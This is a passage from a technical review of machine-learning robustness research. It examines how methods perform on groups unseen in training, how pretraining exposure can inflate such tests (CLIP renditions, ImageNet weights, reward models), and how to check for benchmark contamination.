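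On ImageNetBG and Living17, reweighting and two other reweighting methods score exactly the same as ERM, down to the error bars. This is probably because the classes in each dataset are the same size, so class reweighting gives them all the same weight and is equivalent to ERM. Yang and colleagues list no class imbalance for either dataset, and the training sets of 183,006 and 39,780 images divide evenly into their 9 and 17 classes. If the classes are equal in size, class reweighting would have made no difference on seen groups either.

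NICO++ does have imbalanced classes, but its scores are very coarse, with seven methods scoring 25.0, 27.8, 30.6 or 33.3 percent. Three runs would average to these values if the worst group's accuracy were always either 25 or 33.3 percent, so that group probably has very few test images. DFR's lead over ERM may also come from refitting its last layer on the validation set, which includes the combinations missing from training, so those groups were not unseen for DFR.

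Classifier retraining gained 3.4 points on Living17, and a version that reweights the classes gained 5.4. Living17's classes are equal in size, so balancing them can't explain these gains. The gains might come from the second round of training, or they might be chance. The dataset has no attribute labels, so its groups are presumably the 17 classes, with about 100 test images each. At 30 percent accuracy, the standard error for one class is 4.6 points.

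These results are compatible with the claim that balancing does not help on unseen groups, but they are a weak test of it. A better experiment would train on groups of very unequal size, give the methods the group labels, and test on new groups with several hundred images each.

### OoD-Bench's rankings

Ye and colleagues used OoD-Bench to compare 15 methods with ERM on datasets grouped by the kind of shift measured in them. PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have mainly diversity shift, meaning new feature values. Colored MNIST, NICO and a modified CelebA have mainly correlation shift, meaning familiar features relate differently to the label. A method scores +1 for each dataset where its accuracy is above ERM's error bar and −1 for each where it is below.

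| Method | What it does | Diversity shift (4 datasets) | Correlation shift (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Masks some features in training | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Aligns feature distributions | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Randomizes image style | +1 | −2 |
| CORAL | Aligns feature means and covariances | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | Favours features that suit one classifier | −1 | 0 |
| V-REx | Penalizes unequal losses between groups | −1 | +1 |
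| Group DRO | Minimizes the worst group's loss | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift, and Group DRO's scores have the expected signs. But these scores ignore how large each difference is. MMD's +2 comes from leading ERM by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets, although it trails by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. Its average accuracy across the four datasets is 69.7 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for ERM.

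The positive scores for V-REx and Group DRO under correlation shift come from Colored MNIST alone. Ye and colleagues used labelled test-group data to select models for Colored MNIST and CelebA, but not for the diversity-shift datasets, so the comparison between the two kinds of shift also reflects a difference in model selection. They say it is unclear whether the results contain a compelling pattern.

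Group DRO gained only 2.6 points over ERM on Colored MNIST, which seems small for a dataset where every combination of label and colour occurs in training. The way the groups were defined probably explains this. OoD-Bench builds on the DomainBed software, which treats each training environment as a group. In the standard version of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour has 20 percent error in its worse training environment, while one that uses only shape has 25 percent. Minimizing the worst environment's error therefore favours colour.

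When the groups are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour classifier's worst-group error rises to 100 percent while the shape classifier's stays at 25 percent, so Group DRO now favours shape. In Jo and colleagues' experiments with these four groups, Group DRO reached 73.1 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 3.4 percent for ERM. Comparisons of methods should therefore state which groups each method used in training.

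### Methods that have helped with unseen groups

To improve on an unseen group, a method needs information about what might change. One source is *targeted augmentation*, which alters training examples in ways that should not affect the label. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on real blurry photos.

*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to choose which image features to replace. A separate network first divides each image into seven regions and computes features for each. The vision-language model then ranks the regions by their relevance to the task. During training, the method keeps the features of the top region, replaces those of the other six with features from another image, and leaves the label unchanged. The same dog might thus appear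 with the surroundings of many different photos, which makes the surroundings a poor guide to the label.

Feng and colleagues tested this on NICO++, leaving two contexts out of training and validation. The table shows average accuracy on those two contexts. "Top regions only" uses the same ranking but discards the less relevant regions.

| New contexts | Plain training | Weight averaging | Top regions only | Rank2Replace |
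|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, rock | 64.1% | 64.4% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| Dim light, grass | 62.8% | 62.5% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Outdoor, water | 58.8% | 58.5% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

Rank2Replace gains 8 to 9 points on each pair, far more than any method gained on unseen groups in WILDS. Discarding the less relevant regions works almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from locating the object, which the vision-language model does. When Feng and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random one, worst-group accuracy across all their datasets fell to 36.1 percent, below the 47.8 percent of plain training.

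The baseline is weak, however. All the methods in the table train a small classifier on fixed features. Zhang and colleagues' ERM models averaged about 77 percent on dim light and grass, higher than Rank2Replace's 71.7, although on a somewhat different version of the data. The experiment doesn't show whether Rank2Replace would improve a stronger model.

SWAD, which averages a model's weights over many training steps, did not improve results here. Feng and colleagues applied it only to the small classifier, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from averaging the weights of a whole network.

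Augmentation can also create a missing combination of familiar attributes. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Delzer and Bender describe and test, makes small changes to a training image until the model's prediction changes. A human expert or a reliable model then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. For a model that relies on backgrounds, the method could turn a waterbird on water into a waterbird on land. Its developers report that it can reduce a model's bias even when some groups have no training examples. It works only if the image generator can produce convincing examples, and repeated expert checks can be expensive.

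A more general approach prepares the model for inputs close to those in the training data. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA with photos of blond men wearing glasses, a combination absent from training.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, usual test | Worst-group accuracy, blond men with glasses | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 29.5 |
| LISA (mixes pairs of examples) | 89.3% | 60.6% | 28.7 |
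| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 30.4 |
| PDE (adds training data in stages) | 91.0% | 56.3% | 34.7 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 18.3 |

PDE scores highest on the usual test but second-lowest on the changed one. Jo and colleagues' method prepares a model only for small shifts in the network's features, and the experiment gives no evidence about larger changes, such as a new hospital.

### Averages over both kinds of test

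Some papers average results over seen-group and unseen-group datasets, which can make a method that helps only on seen groups look generally robust. Feng and colleagues' main score weights four datasets equally. Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift contain only seen groups, while NICO++ is tested on new contexts. The table below shows the gains recalculated separately. Each figure is the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, relative to plain training. For NICO++, the worst group is the harder of the two new contexts.

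| Method | Three seen-group datasets | NICO++, new contexts | Average of all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | +16.9 | −6.7 | +11.0 |
| IRM | +13.6 | −1.3 | +9.9 |
| Group DRO | +7.7 | −0.6 | +5.6 |
| CORAL | −1.3 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Weight averaging | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Top regions only | +16.5 | +9.1 | +14.6 |
| Rank2Replace | +20.2 | +9.6 | +17.5 |

DFR gains 11 points on the combined score but loses 6.7 on the new contexts, probably because it refits the last layer on little data, none of it from those contexts. Feng and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for the refit and balanced them over 60 classes and four contexts. This leaves an average of about 34 to 45 images per combination of class and context, depending on which two contexts are new, and far fewer for the rarest combinations.

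The combined score is three quarters seen-group result and one quarter unseen-group result. A method that gains 10 points on the seen-group datasets would therefore still show a net gain after losing 29 points on NICO++. This weighting also makes one of the paper's best results hard to interpret. Adding IRM to Rank2Replace raises the combined worst-group accuracy from 65.3 to 72.7 percent, but IRM alone helped only on the seen-group datasets, so the increase may not reflect any improvement on new contexts.

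Yang and colleagues average results across nine seen-group datasets and three that contain unseen groups. DFR has the highest overall average of any method, 6.3 points above ERM. It leads ERM by 8.6 points on the nine seen-group datasets but trails it by 0.3 points on the other three.

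## When pretraining may already have covered the group

Rank2Replace, which did well on new contexts such as autumn and dim light, relies on a vision-language model. Such models learn from huge collections of web images, many of which must show autumn leaves or dark rooms. The contexts were new to the small classifier that Feng and colleagues trained, but probably not to the system as a whole.

Developers now build most image and language systems in stages. *Pretraining* fits a large network to broad data, usually from the web, and *fine-tuning* adapts it to a task with a much smaller dataset. A group is unseen by the finished model only if its training share is zero at every stage. If a group is absent from fine-tuning but common in pretraining, a test on it may largely measure how well the model retains what it learned about that group in pretraining. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem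 in Py150 by keeping the model's pretraining repositories out of the test set.

### Leakage through ImageNet weights

Most DomainBed experiments start from a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photos. When the held-out group also consists of photos, the network has learned from similar images before training on the benchmark begins.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of adapting this network. Linear probing retrains only the last layer, while full fine-tuning updates every layer. Full fine-tuning learns more from the training groups, so it should be more accurate on the test group if that accuracy depends mainly on the training groups. Yu and colleagues also used a neural network to measure each test group's distance from ImageNet, where a lower distance means the two are more similar.

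| Test group | Distance from ImageNet | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photos | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, real photos | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| OfficeHome, product images | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |

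Within each dataset, linear probing does best on the groups closest to ImageNet. On PACS sketches, the furthest group, it loses by 31 points.

Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage of test information through the pretrained weights, but the evidence is less clear. Terra Incognita's camera-trap images are photos too, yet full fine-tuning beat linear probing on them by 48.1 to 37.6 percent. Full fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features, so a win for linear probing shows that those features suit the test group, but not that ImageNet contained it.

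The first recommendation in their protocol is to compare methods on networks trained from scratch or with self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. On OfficeHome, linear probing leads full fine-tuning by 2.4 points after labelled pretraining, but trails it by 13.9 points after pretraining with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't make photos an unseen group, though, because the network still trains on ImageNet's photos. The reversal may also occur simply because a single layer can't easily separate the classes using self-supervised features. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, linear probing reached only 7.5 percent, while full fine-tuning reached 53.8.

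Second, they recommend testing each trained model on several unseen groups, which makes it harder to tune the model to any one of them. On three NICO++ contexts, choosing hyperparameters with test data added 1.26 points when they were chosen separately for each context, and 0.72 points when all three shared the same hyperparameters.

Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods under the new protocol. The table shows the average accuracy of six of these methods on five datasets. The last column shows results for a vision transformer, a different type of network.

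| Method | Labelled pretraining (old protocol) | MoCo-v2 pretraining | MoCo-v3 pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| RSC | 69.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 67.6% | 64.9% | 71.3% |

SWAD ranked first each time, 2.0 to 3.3 points ahead of ERM, although this weight-averaging method did not help Feng and colleagues' small classifier. Group DRO scored below ERM each time.

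Among the other methods, RSC rose from seventh to second with MoCo-v2, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. The change in pretraining could explain these shifts, but so could the hyperparameter search, which was different for the old results. Yu and colleagues report that the ranking of methods trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under labelled pretraining, and of 0.58 and 0.60 with the two rankings under self-supervised pretraining. With only ten methods, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so these figures only weakly support the recommendation.

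### Removing a style from the pretraining data

Controlling the pretraining data gives much stronger evidence. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this for CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP is unusually good at recognizing objects in drawings and paintings, which many researchers had taken as evidence that it generalizes to unseen styles.

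Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million captioned web images. They labelled 19,000 by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches and paintings with simplified textures) or ambiguous cases, then used these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest. At least 7.9 percent of the web images were renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch on the 57 million natural images that remained after strict filtering, and also on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

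| Pretraining data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

This is a mixed-to-test comparison at the pretraining stage, because only the group's presence in the training data changes. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than 1 point. More than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions therefore depended on training on renditions. On most rendition test sets, the model trained without renditions kept only about 40 percent of the usual accuracy, and this ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images.

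An earlier study removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's pretraining data and found that the model still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4 percent of the remaining images were renditions, so the group was still in the training data.

On a separate labelled sample, 95 percent of the images that the new filter accepted as natural were natural. The "natural" model may therefore have trained on some renditions, and removing them all could reduce its performance further. The experiment also covers only one pair of styles. Repeating it for hospitals or cameras would require a classifier that can recognize those groups in web data.

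### Splitting the test by what the model already knows

Training CLIP from scratch took several days on four to eight GPUs, and many teams can't do this for larger models. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the test images instead. For each image in five DomainBed datasets, they measured the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and its correct label before fine-tuning. They discarded the images with the lowest scores because many of them had wrong labels, then called images with a similarity above 0.21 "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining".

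| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 30.9 |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 24.1 |
| CLIPood (stays close to the pretrained model) | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 |
| Model also trained on the test groups | 91.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 |

The names of the two sets are misleading, because a low similarity can mean that CLIP never trained on such images, but also that the object is small or the scene contains several things. Even the model that trained on the test groups scored 15.2 points lower on the second set, so over half of CLIPood's drop may come from harder images. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images measures exposure more directly, but it predicted accuracy only weakly.

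The pretrained model's score is the most useful baseline here. On the complete PACS test, CLIP reached 97.0 percent without fine-tuning, and CLIPood reached 96.8 percent. CLIP could already classify images in all four styles, so a reader who saw only CLIPood's score might wrongly credit the method with generalizing from three styles to the fourth.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also concludes that leakage often compromises such tests of pretrained models and proposes harder and more diverse test data. Harder data leave more room for improvement, but a group can be difficult even if the model saw it during pretraining.

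### Fine-tuning on some shortcuts and testing on others

When the pretraining data are closed, researchers can usually control only the later stages of training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models that learn to resist some misleading cues also resist others. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 types of spurious correlation. For example, an umbrella may lead a model to say it is raining when the sun is shining. Each type has one real image with a question that GPT-4o got wrong, and ten synthetic images with the same question.

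The data were split by type, with 70 percent for fine-tuning, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent (about 25 types) for testing. The test types were therefore absent from fine-tuning, but it is unknown how often they occurred in pretraining. The table shows accuracy on the real images of the held-out types and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

| Fine-tuning data | Held-out types, Llama | Held-out types, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
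|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Real images with misleading cues | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with misleading cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Synthetic images raised accuracy on held-out types by about 40 points but lowered it on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene and had previously relied on shortcuts for part of their accuracy on ordinary questions.

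The models may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. Every fine-tuning question with a misleading cue had a tempting wrong option, so doing so would help on the held-out types and hurt on ordinary questions. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching images without cues, which the researchers had already generated while building the benchmark, could help separate the two explanations.

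The held-out types were also similar to types in the fine-tuning data. Two of the six broad categories, visually dominant objects and objects that often appear together, account for 70 percent of the types. Holding out a whole category would be a harder test.

### Reward models tested on other datasets

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. These labels come from particular datasets, so a natural test is to train on one dataset and evaluate on another.

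*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets of questions about images and held out a whole dataset as the unseen group. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on this test. Each reward model started from the same pretrained vision-language model, InternVL2-8B. The held-out dataset was absent from reward-model training but may have been part of InternVL2-8B's earlier training.

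| Training dataset | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4 percent on the training dataset and 68.1 percent on the others. Differences in difficulty between datasets cancel out of this gap, as they do in Calderon and colleagues' averages. The VLFeedback model did better on POVID than on its own test set, perhaps partly because both datasets draw instructions from a collection called LLaVA. Datasets with different names may therefore still share groups.

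A reward model trained and tested on POVID without the images still reached 99.5 percent accuracy. POVID's worse answers are good answers with errors inserted, and the model could apparently recognize them from the wording. Li, Wen and colleagues gave more weight to training pairs on which a text-only model did poorly, which raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent. Reweighting can therefore help on an unseen group if the training data contain some examples where the same shortcut fails.

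Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran a similar test on text, with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small model on the original labels, used it to label more pairs, and trained a larger model on those weaker labels. On datasets not used in this training, the larger model scored 6.4 points below a reference model trained on original labels. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.2 of these points to the weak labels. The other 5.2 would remain even if the larger model were trained on the original labels of its source dataset.

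They reduced the loss by penalizing changes to the pretrained model's internal features:

total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared change in the features

For a Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the penalty raised accuracy by 6.7 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 3.1 points on UltraFeedback. For a Qwen model, it lowered accuracy on the Anthropic data by 2.6 points. The gains suggest that some of the ability to judge a "new" dataset was already present after pretraining. But the datasets differ in their prompts, answers, annotators and standards for a good answer, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the losses.

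*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports training only a linear layer on frozen Llama features, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. Accuracy on UltraFeedback depended partly on how well the training pairs covered the test comparisons. This coverage measure includes only the reward model's training pairs, but the frozen features may reflect a much wider range of data from Llama's earlier training.

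### When the reason for success matters

Someone deploying a model may care only whether it works. If CLIP recognizes sketches because it trained on sketches, a sketch search service still benefits. Yu and colleagues accept this point and recommend the strongest available pretrained weights to anyone who wants the best test performance. They intend their protocol for measuring what a method learns from the training groups.

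The reply works if the deployed model will be used on the tested groups, or on others that pretraining covered equally well. It fails when someone uses the score to predict results on groups missing from the web. In the CLIP experiment, about 41 percent is a reasonable forecast for common kinds of drawing, but the score on a style missing from pretraining could be closer to 18 percent. Pretraining may also not have covered images from a hospital's new type of scanner. The reason for a model's success also matters when comparing training methods, because a strong pretrained model can make an ineffective method look good.

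### Checking for exposure

If the pretraining corpus is open, an evaluator can search it for the group. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of contamination: exact copies of test examples, examples with the same meaning, and examples from the same distribution. The search has to cover the third kind, since a group can be common in the corpus even if it contains none of the test examples.

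Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test problem but from which a model can learn enough to solve it. The search included all of the later-stage data and 1 percent of the pretraining data. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76 percent of problems in CodeForces, a set of competition tasks. Standard filters, which mostly detect matching text, together removed only 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP ones.

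Such searches can report false matches and miss real ones. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to judge up to 100 candidates per problem in each training dataset. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated candidates, about 63 percent of problems would have at least one false match among 100, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a second model recheck the flagged pairs. A search can also miss a group if it covers only part of the corpus. If a group has 100 documents in the whole corpus, a 1 percent random sample will miss all of them 37 percent of the time.

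Exposure to part of a benchmark can also help with the rest. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. They estimate that duplicates naturally occur at a rate of 4 per 10,000 training examples, and at that rate accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Splitting a benchmark at random keeps the test problems out of training, but they still come from a group the model has seen.

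When the pretraining corpus is closed, the evidence is less direct. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a score based on whether adding examples from a dataset to the prompt helps the model. Among datasets absent from training, those most closely related to the training corpus scored highest. A high score can therefore be a sign that the group is familiar to the model, but it doesn't prove that the test data were in the corpus. The check should also cover the model after post-training, because *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that analysing only the pretrained model can hide the effect of contamination.

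Another option is to test on groups created after the data cutoff of the model's last training stage. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research, describes tests on competition problems released after a model's cutoff. The group itself has to be new, so a photo taken last week doesn't qualify if older photos from the same camera are online.

Private groups, such as a hospital that has never released its slides, are often the best choice for a deployment test. The evaluator should still check whether public datasets include the same scanner or stain, because the model may have been pretrained on similar images from other hospitals.

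Results should include the pretrained model's score before fine-tuning and the stage at which each test group was held out. If nothing is known about pretraining, the group should be described as "absent from fine-tuning, pretraining exposure unknown".
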